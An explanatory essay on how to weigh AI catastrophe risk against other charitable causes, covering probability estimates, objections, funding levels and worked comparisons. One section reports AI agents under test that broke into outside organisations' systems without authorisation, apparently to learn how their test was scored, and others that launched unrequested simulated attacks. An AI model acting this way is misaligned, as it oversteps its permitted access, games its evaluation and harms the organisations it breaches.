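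The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, though, and most of these mistakes can be repaired. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used the method all the time. Carlsmith adds that a short argument can hide conditions inside a single premise. His own figures for the three-premise version, 65%, 35% and 20%, again gave about 5%, but he had adjusted the numbers to agree, so this was not an independent check. He accepts that a catastrophe can skip stages, for instance if somebody releases a dangerous system by accident without finding it attractive to deploy. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, and would add a percentage point or two.

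A student can check his work by writing down a direct estimate of the final outcome's probability before he multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from their products. If the student's two figures differ by a factor of ten, he should look for a step whose probability he estimated without assuming that the earlier steps held. He should also ask whether he had reasons for his direct estimate or was just going by his mood.

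### Can a story make it look too large?

The opposite mistake is to be persuaded by one detailed story. A takeover in which an AI steals money, hires people online and orders a virus feels more convincing than the statement that AI might cause a disaster, but every added detail makes the story less probable. Carlsmith had this concern about his own report. The scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future like it are generally wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

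Writers who defend such a story often say that it is only one example of many paths to the same disaster. They may be right, but this reply can inflate an estimate of risk as easily as adding stages to a story can shrink one. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* observes that if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many paths and adds them up, the total will be very large. Ten independent paths with a 2% chance each give a total of 18%, but at 10% each the total is 65%. The paths also may not be independent, since a single good safety technique could block several at once.

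Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so he would multiply the probabilities of those things instead. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* presents Yudkowsky's objection to arguments of that kind. A pessimist could once have "proved" that no program would make pictures people enjoy, because it would have to learn hands, birds, and every kind of composition, and might fail at any of them. In practice, progress on one helped with the others. Either outcome will look unlikely when it is treated as a list of separate requirements, so the donor should try writing the list for both.

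She also shouldn't let the wording of a probability decide the matter. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objects that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that it won't happen. That sounds rash, but both wordings give the same estimate, so neither is more rash than the other, and we hold thousands of beliefs with more than 95% confidence.

### How do the claims stand in late 2026?

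The evidence that powerful AI may come soon has grown much stronger since Shlegeris and Carlsmith wrote, before ChatGPT existed. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure beyond that.

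Forecasters still disagree by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the institute's expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The institute's definition is demanding, since AGI must outdo a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the estimated date for the "first general AI system" on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032. All these dates fall within Shlegeris's 50 years, but a student choosing a career would plan quite differently for 2032 than for 2050.

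It is less clear how much AI has changed the world so far. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, so it needs outside confirmation. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described the same month, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. AI may yet transform the economy, but higher output doesn't necessarily mean people benefit much more.

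Researchers can now study the danger through real incidents as well as thought experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

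These incidents support part of Carlsmith's argument. Nobody had authorised the agents to enter those systems, and METR concluded that their main motive at Hugging Face was apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Seeking access because it helps with a task is the behaviour he predicted. But the agents weren't trying to rule anyone, the damage was far less than $1 trillion, and people found out and stopped them. Both sides' arguments can account for such incidents, so it matters more whether failures become rarer as models improve. One worrying result comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by The Next Web (September 2026). With its safeguards against hacking switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of test runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

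Developers' own ratings have risen too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These companies are rating their own products, and the ratings mostly cover what a model could do rather than what it would try to do.

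All this affects some of the premises in Carlsmith's product more than others. If the student now treats premises 1 and 2 as certain and leaves the others where Carlsmith put them in 2021, the product rises from 5% to about 10%. If he does the same with Thorstad's numbers, the result is still only about one in 700,000. News of faster progress can't raise either estimate much further unless it also changes his mind about alignment or about whether people can correct failures.

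OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that it had shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. This looks like the feedback that Carlsmith hoped for, in which smaller failures lead to stricter practice. It doesn't yet show that a donor can help, because companies had their own reasons to act and it is hard to say what they would have done without outside researchers. METR's investigation is at least one example of useful work that OpenAI did not do alone. Early research also has an advantage it lacked in 2020, because researchers can now test ideas on agents that already misbehave, but any estimate of the benefit per dollar is still a guess.

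The claim that AI safety work is short of money depends on who else funds it, which the next section covers. This claim could have weakened while the others grew stronger, because incidents that make AI look more dangerous also attract new funders.

### Which argument is it?

"AI could go catastrophically wrong" can refer to several different disasters. In 2019, Richard Ngo listed six arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the other five.

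| Argument | It fails if, for example |
|---|---|
| A superintelligent system maximises a badly specified goal, improves itself very fast and seizes control | Abilities grow slowly enough for people to notice and correct mistakes |
| Nobody knows how to make a system adopt the goal its designers intend | Training turns out to give systems the intended goals |
| Companies that take care over alignment lose to those that don't, and AI systems gradually end up with most of the world's resources | Careful companies can stay competitive |
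| No human would use absolute power well for ever, so even an AI that faithfully follows human values could lead to a bad future | Institutions can keep human values acceptable over very long periods |
| People use obedient AI to build weapons, enforce tyranny or attack infrastructure, or make huge mistakes with it | Governments can control the dangerous uses |
| AI will have enormous effects of some kind, so steering it is valuable | Nobody can predictably influence those effects |

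The emphasis has changed over time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concentrated on the first of these. Its pessimistic conclusion depended on a sudden jump in ability, which would leave no time for trial and error and let a single system overpower everyone else. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later argued that gradual progress could also end badly, with human values slowly losing their influence, though it is less clear that they would call the result an existential catastrophe. Others have stressed misuse or war between great powers, neither of which requires misaligned AI.

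Ngo finds it a little suspicious that the field has kept its conclusion but changed its reasons, since its members may have wanted the conclusion all along. But he also imagines someone in the 1930s worrying that nuclear weapons might be used on purpose, go off by accident, destabilise politics, or set off a far larger chain reaction than anyone intended. The last fear proved groundless, but the person was still right to worry about nuclear weapons. Carlsmith thinks the central concern, about powerful agents with bad objectives, has stayed fairly constant. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 experts, found that many of them feared a takeover by misaligned AI, but that the field was more divided on important questions than outsiders might think.

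Which argument the donor accepts determines what her money should buy. If she fears a sudden takeover, she needs research that works before the first serious failure, because there may be no second chance. If she fears companies cutting corners on safety, she might pay for cheaper safety methods or for rules that bind every developer. Neither approach does much to stop a government from using a perfectly obedient AI to spy on its citizens.

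It also determines which numbers she may use. Carlsmith's original and later estimates both exclude misuse. Lifland gave 30% for the scenario in the report but 35–40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way. A writer who mixes the arguments can easily take the probability from one and the stakes from another. For example, criminals will very likely do serious harm with AI, and it would be very bad if humanity lost control of its future, but it doesn't follow that humanity is very likely to lose control.

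## What are the strongest reasons to put other causes first?

Some people put other causes first because they doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Others accept the danger but think their money or time would do more good elsewhere. Another report of AI agents breaking into a company's systems should trouble the first group, but someone in the second who thinks safety research doesn't work can keep giving to bednets. One way to tell the two objections apart is to suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and check whether the objection still holds.

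| Objection | Does it still stand at 10%? |
|---|---|
| Change will be slow, and people will stay in control | No |
| Misaligned AI would trade with people and not overthrow them | No |
| Extra safety work achieves little, or backfires | Yes |
| AI safety already has plenty of money | Yes |
| Humanity's future is worth less than people assume | Yes, but only against arguments that rely on future people |
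| Other causes have better evidence | Yes |

### Slow change and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and predict that it will transform the world, but over decades. A new method must first be turned into a product, then people must learn to use it, and then organisations and laws must adapt. A more capable model does little to speed up the later stages. They report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

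Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety, and note that a reader can accept either argument without the other. They argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved itself on minor ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system might instead behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, and think developers have the advantage because they can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to catch it lying.

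They would also put most of the defences outside the model. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, so filters and secure browsers protect people better than a model that refuses to write the email. Stronger defences of this kind would also limit what a misaligned system could do.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid called YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast misalignment with nuclear war, where more observation probably wouldn't settle the matter. In an earlier essay, which they list in *At a glance*, they argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide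 policy.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't make the risk less urgent. If the asteroid had been a month away, a 2% chance would have justified evacuating cities before the next measurement. AI safety researchers also try to find out whether the risk is zero, so this argument gives the donor a reason to fund some of them.

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had surveyed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. AI Futures Project answers that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's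 guide cites a different survey, in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Since the two sides differ this much on what doctors already do, their forecasts are unlikely to agree.

AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that hospitals hardly matter as adopters of AI compared with AI companies, governments and armies. An AI company can use its latest model to help build the next one without waiting for a regulator or a training course. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving itself. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break of that kind in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*

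By Anthropic's own figures, given earlier, AI leads a growing share of its research. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) tested whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

Two of their other claims look weaker than they did in 2025. The guide places AI's risks in deployment rather than development, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them. Better security at the target, though, is the sort of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real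 donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests, so the prediction may survive on a strict reading. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that effects that are gradual at first needn't stay gradual.

Accepting the whole case doesn't by itself give a donor a reason to buy bednets. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats valid things to worry about and is glad that people research them. He and his colleagues want more resilience, meaning a society that can absorb unexpected harm, and Kapoor and colleagues describe this as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Governments have been reluctant to pay for it, according to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Protecting hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks also counts as AI safety in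 the broad sense. So their argument bears at least as much on which AI projects a donor should fund as on whether to fund any.

### Misaligned AI might settle for trade

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up and still considers himself an effective altruist, expects AI systems to become smarter than people but doubts that this will end in a takeover. He thinks no single system will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. He expects systems with their own goals to do better by campaigning for legal rights, taking jobs and owning property, and people to gain from trading with them. He compares these systems to genetically engineered humans, who might outdo the rest of us at everything and still have no reason to start a coup.

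He also expects alignment to be fairly easy. GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality and act on it. Judging an action is usually easier than devising it, so people can train a system slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to help train an even smarter one.

The weak point in the first argument is that trade suits the stronger party only while taking things by force would be worse for it. People trade with their neighbours but cleared forests without negotiating with the animals that lived there. Barnett's argument depends on there being many AI systems of similar strength, or institutions that stay strong enough to restrain them, and either condition could fail as the gap between AI systems and people widens. The second argument has been partly tested. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used a chain of successively larger models, each supervising the next, which helped with chess puzzles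 but not with judging a chatbot's answers. GPT-4's good behaviour is also weaker evidence now that agents which work for days on their own have hacked into companies.

He also thinks misaligned AI systems would probably be conscious and share many human concepts, and he sees no impartial reason to prefer a future run by humans to one shared with them. This argument denies Carlsmith's sixth premise, that humans losing control would be a catastrophe, but doesn't change the chance of it happening. Someone who agrees would have to be fairly confident that the systems had lives worth living, and would still have a reason to prevent a takeover in which people died.

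Barnett wants faster AI development partly because it could cure ageing and other diseases in time to help people alive today, although he wouldn't accept an increase of about 40 percentage points in the risk of extinction to get it. This is an argument against pausing AI or regulating it heavily, but it gives little reason to oppose research that makes systems safer without delaying them. The donor could agree with him and still fund such research.

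### Extra work may do little, or make things worse

Even if the danger is real, a sceptic can point out that nobody has shown how much any grant reduces it. Malaria researchers can compare deaths in villages that received nets with deaths in villages that didn't, but AI safety researchers can't observe a world without AI safety work to compare with ours.

The largest funder has the same difficulty. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the evidence of progress is mostly the size and speed of its grants. It approved one grant of $10 million, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving stresses that moving money isn't its goal, and treats the totals as a sign that it is finding good opportunities. But the people who judge whether an opportunity is good are the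 same people who approve the grant. They may well be right, though outsiders have few ways to check.

*List of arguments against working on AI safety*, an entry on a personal wiki, lists another argument, that extra research is unnecessary if AI will be safe anyway and useless if alignment is practically impossible. The reply is that research can make the difference in the cases between the two. Suppose the student thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be safe anyway, a 20% chance that nothing will help, and a 20% chance that the outcome depends on how much work people do. Research is then worth only a fifth of what it would be if the outcome certainly depended on it.

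The same list includes the worry that safety work could do harm by drawing people into AI development or by making companies race harder. The list cites no evidence for this, but there is some in *AI as Normal Technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor remark that alignment has been instrumental in the commercial success of language models. A chatbot that follows instructions and rarely insults its users is safer, but it also sells better, and the revenue helps pay for more powerful models.

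Defenders answer that companies had strong commercial reasons to develop such methods themselves, so safety researchers probably sped up their arrival by months at most. This seems plausible, but it also means the researchers deserve less credit for the benefits. Some safety work has less commercial use, such as investigating incidents or protecting models from theft. The donor can ask a fund which of its projects would also make AI systems more capable or easier to sell.

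The possibility that AI safety work does harm deserves more attention than the thin evidence for it might suggest. High stakes usually favour AI safety, since the chance of preventing an enormous catastrophe could make a grant worthwhile even if it is a hundred times less effective than the donor hopes. But if the grant slightly raises the risk, the larger the possible catastrophe, the more harm the grant does in expectation.

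### AI safety is no longer short of money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million it committed in August. For comparison, it directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

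Other funders are growing too. The estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* total about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some grants appear twice and many entries are guesses, such as the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, but this has to cover several causes, including life sciences. Even the part for AI includes work on biosecurity and on how AI affects young people.

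Global health has a similar donor. GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective health programmes, announced in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that Coefficient Giving had raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion. The last row of the table comes from Tom's Hardware (2026) and covers all capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, including some spending unrelated to AI.

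| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| All funders in the bulletin, AI safety | about $550 million | nearly $1.8 billion |
| GiveWell, all grants | $418 million | about $1 billion |
| Capital spending by four technology companies | $410 billion | $725 billion |

People who call AI safety neglected usually cite the last row. The four companies plan to spend about $400 for every dollar that philanthropists put into safety. This ratio shows how fast the companies are building, but it is weak evidence of what the next safety dollar would achieve. Builders also spend far more than fire brigades do, but that alone doesn't show that fire brigades need more money.

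If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier argument about tractability, tripling the funding cuts the value of the next dollar to about a third. This alone would not overturn a large advantage. In the donor's invented calculation, the fund's 40-fold lead over bednets would shrink to about 13-fold.

The comparison also depends on how well funded the other causes are. Governments have cut foreign aid, and about $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half of 2026 went to urgent needs that the cuts created. GiveWell has also lowered the good a programme must do per dollar from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, because it expects to have more money. So the marginal health grant also does less good than before, though GiveWell says that needs still far exceed its funds. Farmed animals may be the most neglected cause. Work against factory farming received less than $100 million a year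 in the old 80,000 Hours estimate, and even if that has since tripled, it is a sixth of what funders expect to spend on AI safety this year.

Supporters reply that AI safety is short of people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, and that 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own shortage of staff is the main limit on its impact. If so, the objection applies much more to the donor than to the student. As money becomes plentiful, the student's first ten years of work may become more valuable to the field, provided he is good at the work, while the donor's $10,000 matters less.

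She might still find something that the big funders miss. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, while the Long-Term Future Fund takes applications from individuals and new projects and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. But that fund is in transition and may pay late, so she would have to ask what it could do with her money this year.

### The future may be worth less than it looks

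Many people rank AI safety first because extinction would prevent all future generations from living. Bostrom assumed that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk in Carlsmith's report at about one in five million, argues that sums like this are badly mistaken. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he objects that they ignore background risk. Surviving this century doesn't protect people from the risks of the next. If there is a 1% chance of extinction in every century, people can expect about 100 more centuries rather than 10 million. The same reduction in this century's risk is then worth about 1,000 lives, 100,000 times less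 than in Bostrom's sum.

Another paper by Thorstad, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), concludes that removing all of this century's extinction risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk is large or small. The argument assumes that every century has the same chance of extinction, *r*, and that every century people survive has the same value, *v*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, because people can then expect 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. The gain is therefore (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r* and equals *v* when all of the risk is removed.

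The last column of the table assumes that life improves, so that the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

| Risk in every century | Centuries expected after surviving the risk, counting this one | Gain from removing this century's risk | Gain if later centuries are worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 century | 5 centuries |
| 1% | 100 | 1 century | 100 centuries |
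| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 century | 1,000 centuries |

In a model where the risk of extinction persists century after century, a higher risk never makes prevention more valuable. If life is improving, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable, because the future it saves is likely to end sooner. Yet the people who worry most about extinction tend to think that preventing it is most valuable.

He can avoid this problem by arguing that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Removing this century's risk is then worth 2,000 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries before it falls, the gain drops to about 270. So his argument works only if the risk falls both far and soon. Many people who fear AI do believe this, because they think safe and very powerful AI would protect humanity from pandemics, wars and later AI systems. They could be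 right, but this is a further claim about the distant future, and the usual arguments that AI is dangerous don't support it.

A simpler reply is that the case for AI safety doesn't have to count future generations. When the donor compared the fund with bednets, she counted only the 8 billion people alive today. Many people now working on AI safety expect powerful systems within 20 years and fear for people they know. Thorstad's arithmetic doesn't affect that case. It matters most to people who think the risk is tiny and rely on an enormous future to justify reducing it.

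### Other causes have better evidence

A donor who buys insecticide-treated bednets can be fairly sure that she is helping some young children at risk of preventable death. Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler pooled large randomised trials of the nets in a 2018 review for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They found that nets reduced deaths of young children from all causes by about 17% compared with no nets. A charity can also record what each net costs and check whether families use it. According to GiveWell, more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes.

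Donors have a reason to prefer well-tested options besides wanting to feel certain. People who compare many uncertain options tend to pick one whose value they have overestimated. Imagine 100 research proposals that would each do exactly as much good as bednets, and an evaluator whose estimates are wrong by a random factor of up to 40 in either direction. Her top-ranked proposal will probably look nearly 40 times as good as bednets. Even without dishonesty or an unusual mistake, she will fund it for an advantage that doesn't exist. Estimates based on trials have less room for error, so donors should reduce them less.

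It is hard to know how much to reduce the other estimate. To justify reducing it enough to put bednets first, a critic needs some idea of how large the errors usually are and how much good such projects typically do. There are no finished AI safety projects with known results to work this out from. Uncertainty also doesn't prove that the true value is low, and some proposals near the bottom of the evaluator's list will be better than they look.

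Choosing only what trials can measure would neglect some of the worst dangers. For example, no trial can test whether a treaty prevents a nuclear war. Even GiveWell is widening its approach. Its vaccination team used to fund specific programmes with evidence behind them, and now also asks what stops children from being vaccinated, which is harder to test.

Some critics recommend a compromise in which small donors support proven causes and large foundations take the risks. A donor with only $10,000 to give naturally doesn't want it to achieve nothing, but if she cares only about the good that donors do together, she has little reason to be more cautious than a foundation. Her gift is a small part of what everyone gives, and the people who might benefit don't care whether the money came from her or a foundation. She may have reason to be less confident, because a foundation can hire experts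 to evaluate grants and she can't.

### Which objections would change the ranking most?

The objection that could matter most is that safety work doesn't reduce the risk, or even raises it. If that's true, AI safety shouldn't come first, however great the danger or however many people are at stake. Sceptics haven't shown that it's true, but supporters haven't measured the benefit either, so the donor would learn most by asking a fund about that benefit.

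The next reason is the claim that people will keep control of even very capable systems. Slow adoption alone would change the ranking much less, because a danger that arrives in 30 years can still be worth preventing. But if Thorstad's figure of one in five million is about right for the whole risk, even $10 billion of perfectly successful research could lower the risk by no more than that. The donor's gift would lower it by at most one in 5 trillion, far short of the one in 4 billion needed to match bednets. The fund would go from 40 times better than bednets to at least 1,250 times worse.

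Thorstad's argument about the future could be just as decisive, but for fewer people. One of them is the student who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten million. Removing that risk entirely would save 800 of the people now alive, on average. By the donor's figures, bednets would save as many for $4 million, so only a very long future could justify spending billions on AI safety instead.

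## Which assumptions decide the comparison with other causes?

To rank AI safety against bednets and hen welfare, the donor has to choose values for at least eight assumptions. Evidence could in principle settle the empirical ones, but two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the moral ones.

| Assumption | Kind |
|---|---|
| How likely the catastrophe is | Empirical |
| What share of that risk the money removes | Empirical |
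| What the same money achieves in other causes | Empirical |
| How fast returns diminish in each cause | Empirical |
| How many people will live in the future | Empirical |
| How much those people count | Moral |
| How much a hen's welfare counts against a human's | Both |
| How to treat long shots and possible harm | Moral |

Biologists can study whether hens feel pain and how intense it is, but no study could show whether a given amount of pain matters less in a hen than in a human. Attitude to risk is arguably a matter of rationality more than morality, though evidence can't settle it either. The donor can look for better evidence before she gives if her ranking depends on an empirical assumption, but more reading about AI won't help her if it depends on a moral one.

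### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that $100 million of AI safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. That saves 80,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. Suppose also that global health programmes save a life for $5,000, the round figure used in the donor's earlier drafts. The same $100 million spent on global health then saves 20,000 lives, a quarter as many. The two options save the same number of lives on average if the AI work lowers the risk by only 0.00025 percentage points.

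The $5,000 cost of saving a life is also an assumption, and the true cost varies by place. *Interactive replication of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness*, an online tool that uses GiveWell's figures from November 2025, treats each country as a single unit, although conditions in Sokoto can be very different from those elsewhere in Nigeria. But the cost would have to fall to $1,250 a life for global health to match AI safety.

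The calculation hasn't yet used the size of the risk, which matters because nobody can remove more risk than there is, and because a reduction is easier to judge as a share of the risk than as a tiny number of percentage points.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share removed by a fall of 0.001 points | Share needed to match global health |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
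| 1 in 10 million | More than all of it | More than all of it |

Funders expect to spend nearly $1.8 billion on AI safety in 2026, 18 times the sum in the example. If all of it reduced risk at the break-even rate, a year's spending would remove 0.045% of a 10% risk, or 4.5% of a 0.1% risk. The first reduction is easy to believe, but the second is a bolder claim. The share that spending can remove may also depend on why the risk is small. Someone who puts it at 0.1% because AI companies will fix the problems themselves should expect outside money to remove very little of what remains.

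Diminishing returns change the result more slowly. If returns are logarithmic, AI safety's fourfold lead would last until yearly spending reached about $7.2 billion, assuming global health donations did not become less effective. The donor should therefore worry most about her estimate of the reduction in risk. It could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a factor of four is enough to reverse the ranking.

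### Future people and long shots

So far she has counted only people alive today. Suppose preventing the catastrophe would also allow 80 billion people to live in later centuries. If she counts each of them a tenth as much as someone alive now, they add the equivalent of 8 billion people, and the AI work does 8 times as much good as global health. If she counts them fully, it does 44 times as much.

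Eighty billion is a cautious number. Bostrom's calculation had 10¹⁶ future lives, and with that many, a weight of one in a million would add 10 billion people, more than everyone now alive. When the future is this large, it hardly matters whether the weight is 0.001 or 0.5, but it matters a great deal whether it is zero. (The children whom bednets save will have descendants too, but bednets have little effect on whether humanity survives.)

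The 80,000 expected lives are also an average of two very different outcomes. In one case out of 100,000 the AI money saves 8 billion people, and in all the others it saves nobody. Some donors don't want to take that bet even at favourable odds. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, distinguishes three kinds of aversion to risk:

- Aversion to the worst outcomes, which gives extra weight to preventing disasters.
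- Aversion to making no difference, or to doing harm.
- Aversion to acting on probabilities that nobody knows.

The first kind of risk aversion gives a donor an extra reason to fund AI safety if she thinks it works, while the other two usually count in favour of bednets. So a donor who says only that she is risk-averse could be arguing for either side.

### Adding hens

To include the hens, the donor can use a year of healthy life as the common unit. If each human life saved counts as 50 healthy years, $100 million buys 1 million healthy years in global health and 4 million in AI safety. Using 50 years for both slightly favors AI safety, because a catastrophe would kill old people as well as children.

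In Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, Laura Duffy estimates that campaigns to get hens out of cages help about 10 hens per dollar, with a range from 3.6 to 29. At that rate, $100 million would help a billion hens, though returns would surely fall long before then. If leaving the cage improves one year of a hen's life by a tenth of what a healthy year is worth to her, helping a billion hens would produce the equivalent of 100 million healthy hen-years. Comparing that benefit with those of other causes would then require only a moral weight for hens.

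| Weight of a hen's year against a human's | Hen campaigns, in healthy human years | Global health | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1 million | 4 million |
| 0.02 | 2 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| 0.4 | 40 million | 1 million | 4 million |

The hens overtake global health at a weight of 0.01 and AI safety at 0.04. Rethink Priorities uses 0.4 for chickens in one of its worked examples but does not present it as its own estimate. The assumptions also interact. A donor who gave hens a weight of 0.4 but fully counted the 80 billion future people would put AI safety slightly ahead again, with 44 million years to the hens' 40 million.

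The highest weight in the table is 400 times the lowest, while the top of Duffy's range for the number of hens is eight times the bottom. Agreement about the weight would therefore do more to settle the comparison than better evidence about the campaigns. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* similarly says that in its own comparison, beliefs about animals, risk and the far future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness.

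### Earlier research on the value of reducing the risk

In 2023 Rethink Priorities began a series of studies to test the claim, influential in effective altruism, that reducing existential risk has the highest expected value of any cause. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024), which summarises the results, reports that this work could be orders of magnitude more cost-effective than other causes, about equal, or worse, depending on several assumptions that are very difficult to assess.

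A study by Duffy counted only the next 120 to 180 years. Its results depended mainly on how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) $1 billion of work would take off the risk. Surveys of researchers in the field typically gave between 0.1 and 10 for an effective project. Below about 1.5, the work was roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Much larger reductions made it 10 to 50 times as cost-effective, and the most favourable assumptions, some of them very implausible, made it only about 100 times as cost-effective. Cage-free campaigns did at least as well as work on existential risk in every plausible scenario when the study used Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much animals can feel.

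In the same unit, the worked example assumed a reduction of 1 basis point per $1 billion. Its break-even value is 0.25 basis points, and the researchers' range includes values above and below that. The donor's earlier guess that $10 billion would lower the risk by a whole percentage point equals 10 basis points per $1 billion, so she had unknowingly chosen the top of the range.

Duffy's model also allowed for work that achieves nothing or backfires. In one of her scenarios, the work has a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 55% chance that any effect is good. If a good effect lowers the risk by 10 basis points per $1 billion and a bad one raises it by the same amount, the expected reduction is 20% of (5.5 − 4.5), or 0.2 basis points, which is just below the break-even value. If a bad effect is only half as large as a good one, the expected reduction is 0.65 basis points, and AI safety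 is ahead again. The size of the possible harm can therefore decide the comparison, and a donor who asks a fund only how much good its projects might do will miss it.

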